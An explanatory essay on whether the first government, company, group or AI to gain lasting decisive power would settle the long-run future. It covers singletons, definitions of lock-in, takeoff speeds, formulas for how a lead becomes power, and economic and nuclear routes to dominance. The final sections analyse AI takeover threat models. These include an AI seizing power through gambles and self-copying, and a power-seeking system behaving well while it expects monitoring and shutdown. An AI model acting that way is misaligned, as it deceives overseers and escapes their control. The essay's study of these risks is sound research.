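# Does the First Entity with Lasting Decisive Power Determine the Long-Run Future?

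## What the question asks, and the terms it needs

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a human can. Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in almost every field. Philosophers and AI researchers have argued since the early 2000s about how such systems would change the distribution of power. A recurring idea is that one government, company, small group or AI system could emerge from the transition to advanced AI strong enough to override everyone else. It could then keep its position for as long as it liked, which would settle the rest of history, perhaps for millions of years.

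Three claims tend to travel together here:

1. The long-run future is still open after superhuman AI arrives. Quite different outcomes remain likely, and what someone does can still change which of them comes about.
2. Some entity will eventually hold power that it can keep.
3. The first entity to hold such power fixes what follows.

A person can accept one of these and reject the others. *God Hates Singletons* (2023), a sceptical essay in Palladium magazine, grants that AI systems may improve themselves far beyond human level, but predicts that the result will be a new ecosystem of life that goes on struggling as life always has. On this view, the future stays open and nobody ever holds lasting power, so the question of what the first holder would do with it does not arise.

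In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill calls it reasonably likely that a single dominant power will arise in the decades after AGI, and he thinks such a power could entrench itself indefinitely. But he adds that even a world dictator might later cede power, or change course after long reflection. The dictator's rise would therefore greatly change the odds of different long-run outcomes without determining which one occurs.

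*AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026) describes a fast scenario in which the first self-improving AGI pulls ahead so quickly that it cripples rivals who were only slightly behind. Everything then depends on that system's goals. Someone who expects this believes that lasting power will exist and that its first holder will decide the outcome. They deny that the future stays open for any useful length of time after superhuman AI arrives, so they think the chance to influence it comes before then.

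The long-run future could also become fixed with no single group in charge. MacAskill points out that if holding territory comes to require far fewer resources than taking it, a condition called *defence dominance*, a balance of power among several groups could stay as it is indefinitely.

### Decisive power and lasting power

An entity has *decisive* power when it could override all its rivals combined. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the position that gives an entity this power a *decisive strategic advantage*, meaning enough superiority, technological or otherwise, for complete world domination. A *long-term-decisive* entity has decisive power and can keep it for as long as it chooses.

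Past empires show why the second half of that definition matters. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) note in *AGI and Lock-in* that the Aztec empire lasted about a century before Spanish conquistadors and their native allies invaded it, and that Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years. Both faced strong outside enemies even at their height, so neither had fully decisive power. But even if one of them had conquered the whole world, its rulers would have aged and died, successors with other ideas would have taken over, new technologies would have favoured new ways of living, and the army could have staged a coup. Finnveden and colleagues argue that AGI could remove all of these sources of instability. If they are wrong, an entity could dominate the planet for a generation and then lose power.

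The words "as long as it chooses" also matter, because an entity that could rule forever may choose to arrange elections and retire after ten years. Even if we know that a long-term-decisive entity exists, we know very little about the outcome until we also know what it wants and whether it will keep wanting it.

An *unconstrained agent* is one that no law, rival or institution can stop from doing what it has decided to do. It may still restrain itself, for instance by keeping its promises. A competitor that makes a choice less attractive doesn't stop the agent from making it, so a world can contain several unconstrained agents that compete with one another, provided no court can bind them and each is too strong for the others to coerce.

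With a single unconstrained agent, the future depends on that agent's aims and competence. With several, it also depends on how they interact, and the result may be something none of them wanted. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi defines an *evolutionary future* as one where competition between actors pushes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. His example is farming. Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than hunter-gatherers, but farmland fed more people, so farming societies tended to win the fights over territory. The hunter-gatherers had to migrate, die or take up farming.

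Several agents could share lasting control of the future. Takahashi (2023), in *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence*, describes a multipolar scenario in which a single dominant superintelligence is technically possible, but politics or the interactions between the agents prevent one from emerging. *The Choice Transition*, an essay on what drives history, describes a shift after which deliberate steering, rather than blind processes such as arms races, decides which new forces shape the world. This requires actors who can see far enough ahead, care about the long run, and can coordinate. Many people with conflicting preferences could manage it together, and the essay's example is a liberal democracy with a sufficiently informed electorate.

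### Singletons

A well-coordinated world of many agents counts as one agent under Bostrom's concept of a *singleton*, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. Bostrom published informal remarks on the idea in 2002 and wrote them up as *What is a Singleton?* (2005), a short note that a philosophy journal printed in 2006. A singleton can prevent any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy, and it effectively controls the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. A world government on Earth would not qualify if independent space colonies or alien civilisations lay within reach. But many singletons could exist in one universe if they were too far apart to affect each other.

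Bostrom means "agency" very broadly. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, or a friendly superintelligent machine so powerful that nobody could thwart its plans. All sufficiently advanced cultures would together form a singleton if they came to accept the same basic values. A moral code that required followers to favour one another would also be a singleton once it had spread so far that holdouts found it in their own interest to join. A singleton may contain an enormous variety of people pursuing their own aims. A superintelligent one might stay almost undetectable, enforcing a few background conditions and otherwise leaving its inhabitants alone.

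Some later writers use the word more narrowly. Zweibelson (2023), writing about military affairs, uses it to mean an AI that takes over central decision-making for organisations or whole societies. The broad version is more useful here because it includes cases in which nobody seizes power, such as a shared moral code coming to govern the world. In that case, it is hard to say who the "first decisive entity" was.

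Singletons can be good, bad or neutral. A good one could prevent arms races, or a race to colonise space that used up the resources being sought. It could also change evolutionary pressures that would otherwise lead to terrible outcomes. A bad one would ruin a whole civilisation. When a single state goes wrong today, competitors may overtake it, some of its people may emigrate, and a flourishing neighbour may inspire reform, but none of this could happen under a bad singleton because it would have no competitors or neighbours.

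Bostrom thought it more likely than not that Earth-originating intelligent life will eventually form a singleton, and cited the growth of social organisation from hunter-gatherer bands through city-states to nation states and international bodies. This is fairly weak evidence, since organisation could keep growing without reaching a single top level. He also noted that technologies such as cryptography might work against some kinds of singleton, and wrote only that a singleton *might* be perpetually stable if surveillance and similar technologies became good enough. An agency with decisive power could also decline to use it, in which case a long-term-decisive entity would exist but no singleton would form.

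### Lock-in, and why the word is awkward

Arguments about permanence usually rely on the term "lock-in". In his Cold Takes blog post *Weak point in "most important century"*, Holden Karnofsky describes lock-in as key things about society, such as who is in power or which religions dominate, staying in place indefinitely, plausibly for billions of years. He calls the opposite "dynamism", where such things change over decades, centuries or millennia. These definitions are clear enough for most people to use, but they are hard to apply to borderline cases, such as a ruler who could change everything tomorrow and never does.

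In *The Precipice*, Ord (2020) describes catastrophe as humanity losing its potential by getting locked into a bad set of futures, whether through extinction, a collapse from which civilisation cannot recover, or a dystopia with no way out. He defines lock-in as the point when key aspects of civilisation's future have become almost impossible to change. Finnveden and colleagues reject this test because the answer depends on whose options one counts. For example, a society might be run by AI systems whose designers made them dislike certain reforms. The systems could carry out the reforms but would never want to, so it is unclear whether reform is possible.

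Their definition uses probability instead. A feature of the long-run future becomes locked in at some point if there was notable uncertainty about it before then, and only a much smaller set of possibilities has any real chance afterwards. The probabilities are those of an imaginary observer who has watched millions of civilisations like this one but still treats things such as the weather as random. *Global value lock-in* is the special case in which all powerful actors end up with values from a much narrower range and very probably won't adopt any from outside it.

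Human extinction counts as a lock-in under this definition. So does a case with no ruler, in which many independent groups set out to colonise space in different directions and global coordination becomes permanently infeasible. One drawback, which Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge, is that the definition treats a rash individual who freezes a current best guess the same way as a thoughtful society that is still willing to change its mind but has reflected for so long that it is unlikely to.

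MacAskill prefers the term *persistent path-dependence* to "lock-in". An event has persistently path-dependent effects if those effects could easily not have occurred, can be expected to last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and predictably change the expected value of the future. He objects that defining lock-in as a state that is impossible to leave omits what he regards as some of the central cases, in which powerful people could alter society but don't. He also objects that a definition based on a state's persistence is easily too broad or too narrow. *What is Lock-In?*, an essay from Formation Research, defines lock-in as a feature of the world staying stable for a long time, which would make the Great Wall of China an example. A stricter definition would miss a society caught in an endless cycle of boom and bust.

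MacAskill considers the definition in *AGI and Lock-in* the best available. But it doesn't specify how much uncertainty is "notable" or how large a reduction is "significant", so he concludes that it just describes a large amount of predictable path-dependence. His example is whether the United States or China becomes the global hegemon after the creation of aligned superintelligence. This could affect how good the future is, even though either country's system of government might change dramatically over time.

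The definition determines whether a dictator's rise counts as lock-in if the dictator remains free to abdicate. By Ord's test, it is doubtful that the rise has locked anything in. By the probabilistic test, it may be the largest lock-in event in history, provided a well-informed observer could tell that the dictator won't abdicate. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) keeps the term "lock-in" and defines it probabilistically, as civilisation entering either a state that it is extremely unlikely ever to leave or that state's "basin of attraction", the range of conditions from which it would slide into the state.

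### Five pictures of the long run

Finnveden and colleagues set out five claims that someone might make about the next millions or trillions of years:

- **Extinction.** Humanity will almost certainly die out within a million years.
- **Darwinian expansion.** Intelligent life will spread through the stars and evolve towards maximal reproductive fitness.
- **Moral convergence.** Reflection will reliably lead intelligent life to one particular higher goal, such as the happiness of all creatures.
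- **Permanent unpredictability.** At no point will anyone be able to predict what intelligent beings will choose to do over the following thousand years.
- **Early contingency, then stability.** Many features of society can last for millions or trillions of years, but in many different shapes, so the long run depends on what happens early on.

They argue for early contingency followed by stability, though mostly as a claim about what AGI would make feasible. They think permanent unpredictability is unlikely, and accept that one could reasonably argue that any of the other three is the probable end point.

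The first long-term-decisive entity matters most if early contingency is followed by stability, because its aims can then go on shaping events for as long as civilisation lasts. Human extinction would end a human ruler's influence, but not necessarily an AI ruler's. MacAskill notes that an AI that disempowered or killed humanity would probably go on to build a growing civilisation of its own, so the first decisive entity could matter enormously even if humanity died out.

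If expansion is Darwinian, the first ruler matters little, because selection erodes its aims. But a ruler that could keep its power could also forbid the practices that selection rewards. Assadi lists three things that could in principle stop an evolutionary future: a world government, strong coordination among many actors, and a strong advantage for defenders. Anyone confident of the Darwinian picture therefore has to believe that no long-term-decisive entity will arise, or that it will choose not to interfere.

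If moral convergence is right, the long-run outcome doesn't depend on which entity first gains lasting decisive power, so long as that entity engages in moral reflection. That condition is demanding. An immortal dictator might learn what is morally valuable and not care, as *Beyond Existential Risk* points out, or might refuse to find out in order to keep their present preferences. Finnveden and colleagues concede that all philosophically ambitious institutions might eventually converge on similar behaviour. In that case, only institutions that shut down some of their own philosophical inquiry could hold on to other values, so the first entity's character would still matter at least in determining whether it did so.

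Under permanent unpredictability, a first ruler might have huge effects and even stay in power. But nobody could predict what it would do, so nobody would have grounds for preferring one candidate to another.

Even if early events could have gone differently and their results last, the first decisive entity may not matter. The early event that shapes the future might be a treaty, or a division of star systems among dozens of groups, none of which could ever have overridden the rest. For a single entity to shape the future in this way, it would first have to turn a lead in AI into power over everyone else.

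## How a lead in AI could turn into decisive power

A lead in AI starts as a lead in time. One project can do today what its closest rival will be able to do in, say, four months. For that lead to become decisive power, being four months ahead must first make the leader's systems several times more capable than anyone else's at the same moment. The extra capability must then produce extra economic or military strength. Finally, the leader must be strong enough to override everyone else combined, and willing to do it.

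### Bostrom's argument

Bostrom gave the standard version of the argument in *Superintelligence* (2014). He compares the gap between projects with the length of the *takeoff*, the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. In the technological races he looked at, the leader was usually a few months to a few years ahead of the next project. If takeoff lasts days or weeks, the leader will probably finish before anyone else starts. If it lasts decades, many projects will go through it at the same time, and a gap of a few months will hardly matter.

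The outcome of a takeoff lasting months or a few years is harder to predict, because a second project might begin its own takeoff before the first has finished. Bostrom thinks the first could still gain a decisive lead. Progress speeds up during a takeoff, so when the leader reaches superintelligence, the runner-up may still be in the slow early stage. He also lists factors that could widen or narrow the gap, such as how quickly ideas spread, whether governments regulate the leader or confiscate its winnings, and how easily a project can keep a large lead.

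Expectations about the length of takeoff have changed since then. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, an essay on how an actor might achieve world domination with AI, says that some early writers expected AI to consist of explicitly written programs. Such a program wouldn't need long training, so it could improve itself repeatedly and become superintelligent within hours or weeks. Because large language models take a long time to train, the essay estimates that a takeoff based on them would last months to years. This makes it more likely that several projects take off together and less likely that any of them gains a decisive advantage.

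### What a lead in time is worth

The calculations in this section are illustrations. They are based on the assumptions that capability can be measured by a single number and that the follower reaches each level a fixed time L after the leader.

If capability doubles every D months, a leader L months ahead is 2^(L/D) times as capable as its rival. A four-month lead makes the leader twice as capable when capability doubles every four months, and 16 times as capable when it doubles every month. Faster progress can therefore widen the capability gap even if the lead in months stays the same.

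AI systems might also do the research that improves AI, with each doubling of their capability more than doubling the speed of progress. If the speed rises with the square of capability, for example, capability follows the curve 1/(T − t), which becomes infinite at time T. A follower that lags by time L has capability 1/(T + L − t), so the leader is 1 + L/(T − t) times as capable. With a four-month lead, the leader is five times as capable as the follower one month before T.

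But each doubling of capability might less than double the speed of progress, because the remaining discoveries are harder to make. If the speed rises only with the square root of capability, capability grows as the square of the time since the leader started. The ratio is then (t/(t − L))², which shrinks towards 1, so the same four-month lead gives a smaller and smaller relative advantage.

| How capability grows | Ratio from a lead of L | Value of a four-month lead |
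|---|---|---|
| Doubling every D months | 2^(L/D) | 2x at a four-month doubling time, 16x at one month |
| Towards infinity at time T | 1 + L/(T − t) | 2x four months before T, 5x one month before, about 121x one day before |
| As the square of time | (t/(t − L))² | 2.25x after one year, 1.19x after four years |

No real quantity becomes infinite, so the middle row stops applying when the leader reaches some physical limit. The follower reaches the same limit L later. Even in the most explosive case, a four-month lead gives the leader only four months at the limit before its rival catches up, and it would have to use that time to do something its rival couldn't later undo.

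None of these formulas allows for copying. To include it, let g be the natural logarithm of the ratio between leader and follower. Suppose the leader's own research widens g at a rate s, while copying closes a fraction c of it each month:

dg/dt = s − cg

The gap g stops growing when it reaches s/c. If the leader would otherwise grow about 10% a month faster than its rival (s = 0.1), and copying closes a fifth of the gap each month (c = 0.2), g settles at 0.5. That is a ratio of about 1.65, and the leader gets no further ahead however long the race lasts.

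If s rises tenfold while c stays the same, g settles at 5 and the ratio at about 148. If copying also speeds up tenfold, the ratio goes back to 1.65. The ratio therefore depends heavily on whether copying speeds up along with everything else.

### The dispute over slower takeoffs

In 2014, the AI researcher Paul Christiano set out reasons to doubt that a small group would gain a decisive advantage. New technologies normally spread through the whole world, or at least through a country or wartime coalition. A small group with a better technology does further research more slowly than everyone else combined, unless its advantage is large enough to make up for its small size. It also usually earns more by selling or leasing the technology than by keeping it to itself.

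Christiano estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold increase in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. That would make it equivalent to a $10 trillion effort, which is still a modest fraction of world output. A thousandfold increase would leave it smaller than the world's militaries. He thought a jump as large as 10,000-fold was conceivable but unlikely. A project spending $100 billion would need only a hundredfold increase to reach the same $10 trillion.

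One reply was that a project could win without outproducing the whole economy. It could defeat the world's armed forces, which are a small part of that economy, and a lead in a single field of military technology might be enough to do so. Or it could steal resources faster than everyone else produced them. Christiano answered that AI looked better suited to productive work than to war, which requires large investments in people and equipment. He thought a firm that dominated the economy was much more likely to have its assets confiscated than to seize other people's.

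He took more seriously the possibility that one resource suddenly becomes far more important than the others. If AI research capacity grew from a small part of the world's wealth to most of it, a company that had held 0.01% of the total could end up with 90%. That would be dangerous mainly if it happened quickly and nobody expected it.

Christiano later said he expected a future like the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster. Many people concluded that no single project would get far enough ahead to take over. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, accepted Christiano's picture but argued that there was at least a 30% chance that a single AI project, or a single AI, would gain the ability to take over.

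Kokotajlo claims that several times in the past 300 years, one nation could have conquered the whole world as it was 30 years earlier. For example, the best warships of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, and the Germany of 1939 would probably have defeated the world of 1910. If progress becomes 10 to 100 times faster, the equivalent of a 30-year lead is between about four months and three years. Leads of that length are fairly common in technology. Kokotajlo admits that he is no historian, and he supports the 30-year claim with only a handful of examples, but the claim doesn't have to be exactly right for the argument to work.

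Nobody got 30 years ahead during the Industrial Revolution, even though Britain tried to stop its early industrial technology from leaving the country. Kokotajlo thinks an AI project could do better, because a whole economy leaks far more than one organisation does. Investors or a parent company might support the project for years while it kept its own discoveries secret and used everything its rivals published. Even successful spying may not close a gap quickly. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project but built its first atomic bomb four years after the United States did.

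Rivals might respond by pooling their research, but he expects this to be harder than organising an embargo, because AI research depends heavily on a few very capable people talking in person. A coalition that pooled its research would also be another project that might gain a decisive advantage.

A few months later, Kokotajlo noticed that he had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time, as he explains in his *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* ("DSA" stands for decisive strategic advantage). Suppose the leader has 30 ideas that its rival lacks. If the rival discovers 10 ideas a year, it is three years behind. If general progress becomes ten times faster, the rival discovers 100 ideas a year and is less than four months behind, even though the leader is still 30 ideas ahead.

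The review compares the two projects to identical cars accelerating on a slip road, one of which sets off three seconds before the other. If every project relies on its own discoveries, the distance between the cars grows but the time gap stays at three seconds. If 90% of the leader's new ideas are public, it is as though a strong wind blowing on both cars provides most of their acceleration. The distance still grows slightly, but the time gap shrinks dramatically.

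In the formula 2^(L/D), Kokotajlo had mistakenly assumed that the doubling time D would fall while the lead L stayed the same, which makes L/D rise sharply. If progress comes mostly from shared discoveries, L falls along with D, and L/D barely changes. Keeping a three-year lead throughout a takeoff of this kind would be almost as hard as extending a three-year lead to 30 years during the twentieth century.

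He withdrew the original argument but still thought a decisive advantage was possible. He thought that one corporation doing about 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably be enough. The corporation could take over the US government without fighting it, through lobbying, activism and skulduggery, probably after AI systems it had built or bought had taken over the corporation itself. Christiano agreed that a major world power could plausibly pull ahead and win a war easily.

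### Whether leaders can keep their discoveries secret

*Paths to singleton*, an essay that sorts out the assumptions behind different takeoff scenarios, gives three reasons why leading projects might stay roughly level. Their secrets may leak. Renting out their AI may be the most profitable way to use it, which would let a rich competitor rent the best AI in the world to build another one. Or extra intelligence may not be worth developing beyond a certain point, so the leaders would have no reason to go further while the projects behind them still had a reason to catch up.

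A leader could pull away from its rivals if it gave up the revenue from customers and put all its AI to work on improving itself. This would make sense if investing in intelligence were persistently more profitable than any other investment and had increasing returns.

So far, rivals have been able to copy advances made by the leading AI companies. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), the researcher Tom Davidson points to OpenAI's announcement of o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. The announcement included a graph of how performance improved when the model used more computing power to answer, and he thinks the announcement alone made similar systems much easier to build. The Chinese company DeepSeek then developed its R1 model by copying and improving on American training techniques. When a company sells access to its model, others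 can also train their own models on its outputs.

But these examples come from a period in which humans did most of the research. A comment on the forum version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* argues that leaking and spying happen at a human pace. If China's technological and economic progress were 100 times faster than normal, ideas wouldn't spread to the United States 100 times faster too. In the copying formula, s would rise a hundredfold and c would barely change.

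This is a good objection to relying on the past rate of diffusion, though c might rise too. A rival with its own capable AI could use it to break into the leader's computers or reconstruct a technique from a small clue. The leader could also use AI to defend itself, and it's unclear which side would benefit more.

### How fast AI is improving, and why

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, attributes the growth in AI capabilities to three sources. The computing power used in notable training runs had grown about 4.5x a year since 2010. Better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of performance by a factor of about three each year, and improvements made after the main training run contributed roughly another factor of three. Their combined effect was equivalent to training compute growing more than 30x a year. At exactly 30x, this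 effective training compute doubles every two and a half months, and a six-month lead amounts to about 5.5 times as much of it.

Another measure is the *time horizon* published by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human would need, that a system can complete with a 50% success rate. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, compared with about seven months for 2019 to 2025. The UK AI Security Institute, in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), later calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months for a stricter version that requires an 80% success rate. On those figures, a four-month lead would let the leader's systems complete tasks 2 to 2.5 times as long.

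A shorter doubling time could mean that AI has started to speed up AI research, or simply that companies are spending much more on computing. To tell these apart, one would have to know how fast AI would improve if AI systems did the research and the supply of chips stopped growing.

MacAskill and Moorhouse write that global research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while total AI cognitive labour is growing more than 500 times faster than total human cognitive labour. Once AI's contribution to research rivals that of humans, they expect total research effort to start growing far more quickly, and they think a century's worth of technological progress would likely follow in less than a decade.

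That argument is about the supply of researchers, but a self-sustaining loop also requires them to keep making discoveries. If each advance is harder to find than the last, a growing population of AI researchers might be just enough to keep progress steady. Long training runs also limit how often a new design can improve on the one before. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* also predicts uneven progress. Mathematics and computer science would speed up most, while slow or expensive experiments would hold back drug development and high-energy physics. A software loop is still possible, but these constraints make it hard to get from a high growth rate to the middle row of the table above.

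### Capability scores and power

Test scores don't convert into money or military force at a fixed rate, so a capability ratio of 16 doesn't mean that the leader is 16 times as powerful. A system that can complete tasks twice as long might be only slightly more useful to an army, or it might be the first that can design a weapon without human help.

The computer scientist Ernest Davis, in a review of Bostrom's book quoted in *Superintelligence 8*, objects to the assumption that a large gain in intelligence must bring a correspondingly large gain in power. Critics cited in *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* make a similar point about weapons. Designing a "wonderweapon" may take intelligence, but building one takes energy, materials and physical experiments. The armed forces then have to integrate it with everything else they use, and it may not work properly the first time.

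As a rough illustration of how much physical resources could matter, suppose that strength is the square root of the product of AI capability and physical assets, such as factories and weapons. A project with 16 times the AI capability of the rest of the world and a tenth of the physical assets would be only 1.26 times as strong as the rest of the world. The square root is an arbitrary choice, and an AI that could build factories very quickly would soon increase the project's physical assets. Even so, a company with the best AI in the world might be much weaker than a government with the second-best AI and far more physical assets.

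Who owns and controls AI systems also matters. The systems could collectively become far more capable than humanity without giving anyone decisive power, because thousands of people and organisations might control them. For example, a company that sold its AI to every government would transform the world, but it could not give orders to any of those governments.

However, small differences can sometimes be decisive. Kokotajlo compares nations using the Elo system, which rates chess players by their results. A player who is 400 points ahead wins about 90% of the time, though their moves may be only slightly better on average. If wars between AI-equipped states worked like this, a modest advantage in speed and planning could be enough to win them.

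### Could one country outgrow everyone else?

A leader might become dominant without attacking anybody. In a Forethought analysis, Davidson considers whether the country that leads in AI could come to produce nearly all of the world's output. In recent history, countries have grown roughly exponentially, so a country with eight times the output of another stays eight times as large if both grow at the same rate. AGI could change this by letting a country use its output to make more labour, in the form of AI systems and robots, which would produce more output. Growth would get faster as an economy got bigger, so the largest economy would grow fastest. Most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth this much.

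Davidson's example uses the equation

Y(t) = Y₀/(1 − kY₀t)

in which Y₀ is a country's starting output and k is a constant. Output becomes infinite when t reaches 1/(kY₀), which happens sooner for a larger Y₀. A bigger starting economy therefore works just like a lead in time, and the formula 1 + L/(T − t) applies again. As an illustration, suppose one bloc starts with 60% of world output and another with 40%. When the larger has covered 90% of the time to its own T, it produces six times as much as the smaller. At 99%, it produces 51 times as much, or 98% of the total.

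Trade makes this harder for a single country. The United States produces about 25% of world output, and if the countries producing the other 75% traded freely with each other, they would outgrow it. A country or bloc must therefore start with more than half of world output. Davidson thinks the United States might reach that share through its lead in AI. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and he calculates that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70%. (The comparison presumably concerns the ratio of American output to everyone else's, which would go from 1:3 to 8:3, since eight times 25% is more than 100%.) The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

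No country can make everything it needs, and a sudden end to trade would be costly. Chipmaking depends on specialised steps in many countries, and without trade the United States would have to rediscover what the Dutch company ASML knows. But if cutting off trade reduced every country's output to a third of its previous level, a country with more than half of the total would still have more than half. It could recover quickly if its economy were doubling every year or faster. It might instead decouple gradually, or use the threat of decoupling to get a trade deal that let it keep pulling ahead.

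Davidson is least sure about technological diffusion. The leader's AI would be most valuable when combined with workers, factories and raw materials, and most of those are abroad. For example, American AI systems would show German workers how to build robots in German factories, so the next generation of robots would also be in Germany. To prevent this, the American government would have to stop its companies from making very profitable sales. A small group that had seized power in a coup might do this, and so might a group of democracies determined to outgrow authoritarian states. A country in which many companies and voters have a say seems much less likely to do it.

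A bloc might also hesitate because it would set a precedent for some of its members to outgrow the rest. If 51 of 100 people with equal wealth can band together and outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. Davidson doesn't find this argument very convincing, since a common ideology could hold the bloc together, and a single country's government could stop part of its own economy from breaking away.

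Davidson considers it unlikely but "strikingly plausible" that one company could outgrow the world. It would first have to monopolise the most advanced AI, and then acquire more physical capital than everyone else before it lost that monopoly. The world has about $400 trillion of productive physical capital. A company that started with $1 trillion and doubled it every month would have $512 trillion after nine months. But Davidson had estimated that physical capital would take around a year to double just after AGI, and at that rate the company would have only about $1.7 trillion after nine months. He later decided that faster doubling was more plausible, because the company would be using AI that had already gone through a period of very rapid software progress. The government would also have to leave the company alone throughout, even though it would have obvious national security reasons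 to intervene.

Being first to AGI may not be enough. According to Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a conversation between Davidson and MacAskill, authoritarian states may have a structural advantage in rapid industrial growth and could conceivably lose the race to AGI but still win industrial dominance. The research organisation RAND uses *decisive economic advantage* to mean a lead that keeps widening because AI capabilities, their use in the real economy and the reinvestment of the proceeds reinforce each other. A country that was ahead only in capabilities would have a temporary head start.

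Even a country with 90% of world output might not keep that share. It would stop growing when it reached the limits of technology, and other countries would catch up unless it had already used its lead to secure a permanent advantage, such as control of most of the solar system's resources.

### From military superiority to domination

A military route to decisive power has to overcome deterrence. Under *mutually assured destruction*, no nuclear power attacks another because the victim would still be able to retaliate. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* points out that this depends on several assumptions that technology could undermine. The victim's leaders and enough of their weapons have to survive, the leaders have to be willing to strike back, and the retaliation has to hurt the attacker. The last assumption would be weaker if the attacker had good missile defences or shelters,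 or didn't care about the deaths of its own citizens.

One possibility is a *counterforce* strike, which destroys an enemy's weapons before they can be used. *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* suggests that AI-assisted research could help a country find submarines and mobile missile launchers and target them more precisely. To gain a decisive advantage this way, the country would have to disable all its rivals' arsenals at the same time and avoid unacceptable damage in return. Missing a single submarine could make the attack disastrous for the attacker, so even a large improvement in finding submarines may not be enough.

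The United States came close to having such an advantage after the Second World War. It was the only country with atomic bombs until 1949, and for some years after that the Soviet Union had few practical ways to deliver them. According to Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover*, people at the time seriously discussed using the monopoly, including by building up the arsenal, threatening other countries and carrying out the threat if necessary. The mathematician John von Neumann wanted to attack in 1947, according to *My Takeaways From AI 2027*.

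It's debatable whether the American nuclear advantage was decisive. In a forum discussion of *The abruptness of nuclear weapons*, one participant thinks that it probably was, and that the United States could have prevented the Soviet Union from developing nuclear weapons. But the early American arsenal was small, and the Soviet Union had kept fighting after Germany overran much of its territory and industry in 1941 and 1942. According to another comment there, the opportunity ended in 1953, by which time the Soviet Union could have retaliated effectively against any attack.

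The United States didn't try, whatever the exact military balance was. President Eisenhower rejected the kind of war it would have involved, saying, "There just aren't enough bulldozers to scrape the bodies off the streets." Bostrom likewise thinks the moral, economic, political and human damage would have been too great.

### Why an AI might act where the United States did not

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argues that several things that restrain human groups would be weaker in an AI. One is that people usually value each additional unit of something less as they get more of it. A president of a rich, safe country has little to gain from ruling the world and much to lose. Almost any government would refuse a gamble with a 50% chance of world domination and a 50% chance of destruction. An AI might have a goal that more resources would always advance, such as making as much of something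 as possible. If it valued a thousand times the resources a thousand times as much, it would accept the gamble, even at much worse odds.

People also don't always choose the option with the best expected result. They may settle for an outcome that is good enough, follow rules against killing, or hold back when they are unsure what would happen. A superintelligence might understand its chances much better and might have no comparable rules.

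Human conspirators have to worry that an outsider will infiltrate the group, and that a few members will overthrow the rest after it wins. An AI could instead work with copies of itself that all shared its goals. *Paths to singleton* adds that conquest could be more profitable for an AI than for a human ruler. A human society's productivity depends largely on its people's skills, which a conqueror can destroy or fail to use. An AI that captured a rival's computers could run copies of itself on them.

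The strength of these reasons depends on the AI's goals. Developers might manage to give it limited goals or a firm rule against seizing power, and it would then have some of the restraints that the American government had. An AI working for a group of humans would also be restrained by their fears and scruples, at least for as long as they could control it.

Taking over with AI might also do less harm. The United States would have had to kill huge numbers of people, but *My Takeaways From AI 2027* suggests that a superintelligence might be able to change a foreign regime without bloodshed. A government that would never launch a nuclear attack might be willing to do that, particularly if it expected to lose its lead within a year. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* argues that an actor willing to take over would have good reason to use the first method that was nearly certain to work,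 since waiting would give its competitors time to catch up. Those competitors can foresee this, so they have a motive to sabotage a leading AI project, or make a deal with it, while they still can.

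## Which entity could get there first, and whether rivals could stop it

To gain decisive power, an entity would need the best AI models, enough computing power to run them, and a way either to use force or to make force unnecessary. It would also need enough secrecy to act before its rivals could respond. Legitimacy would help, because soldiers, officials and ordinary people are more likely to obey orders they accept as rightful. Nobody has all of these now. The main candidates are an AI company, a state or alliance, a small group inside either, and an AI system acting for itself.

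| Candidate | Computing power | Best models | Armed force | Legitimacy | Secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI company | A lot, but its government can cut it off | Yes | None | Only as a business | Weak against foreign spies |
| State or alliance | Can buy it or seize it | Usually has to get them from companies | Yes | Strongest of the four | Experienced, but big projects leak |
| Small group | Borrows it | Needs privileged access | Has to capture or build it | Some, if its members hold office | Good, since few people need to know |
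| AI system | Uses its developer's until it can get its own | Is one itself | None at first | None, though it could act through people | Depends on how well humans monitor it |

A company will probably have the first superintelligence, since companies train the leading models today. But the company would be in a weak position if its own government objected, because police can enter its data centres and officials can restrict its access to chips. On 16 November 2026, for example, the US Commerce Department issued rules limiting remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

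Companies are also bad at keeping secrets from foreign governments. Kokotajlo told the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez that security experts at major AI companies assume Chinese intelligence has already penetrated those companies and could take whatever it really wanted. Security measures that might work would slow the companies in the race with their competitors.

A state already has an army and a claim to its citizens' obedience, and it can order a company to hand over its models. But it has to recognise what the company has and then get many people to act on it, perhaps within a few months. An alliance would have more chips and legitimacy than any of its members, but it would have to share the models among governments that might later fall out.

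An AI system starts with its own abilities and whatever access people have given it. According to *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, a system trying to take over would choose a plan partly because it expected the plan to lead to takeover. A rational system would also need a realistic chance of success before it tried. A system that expected humans to notice and shut it down would have a reason to behave well, whatever its goals. It might lose that reason once it could copy itself onto computers its developer didn't control, or once people had put it in charge of weapons and factories.

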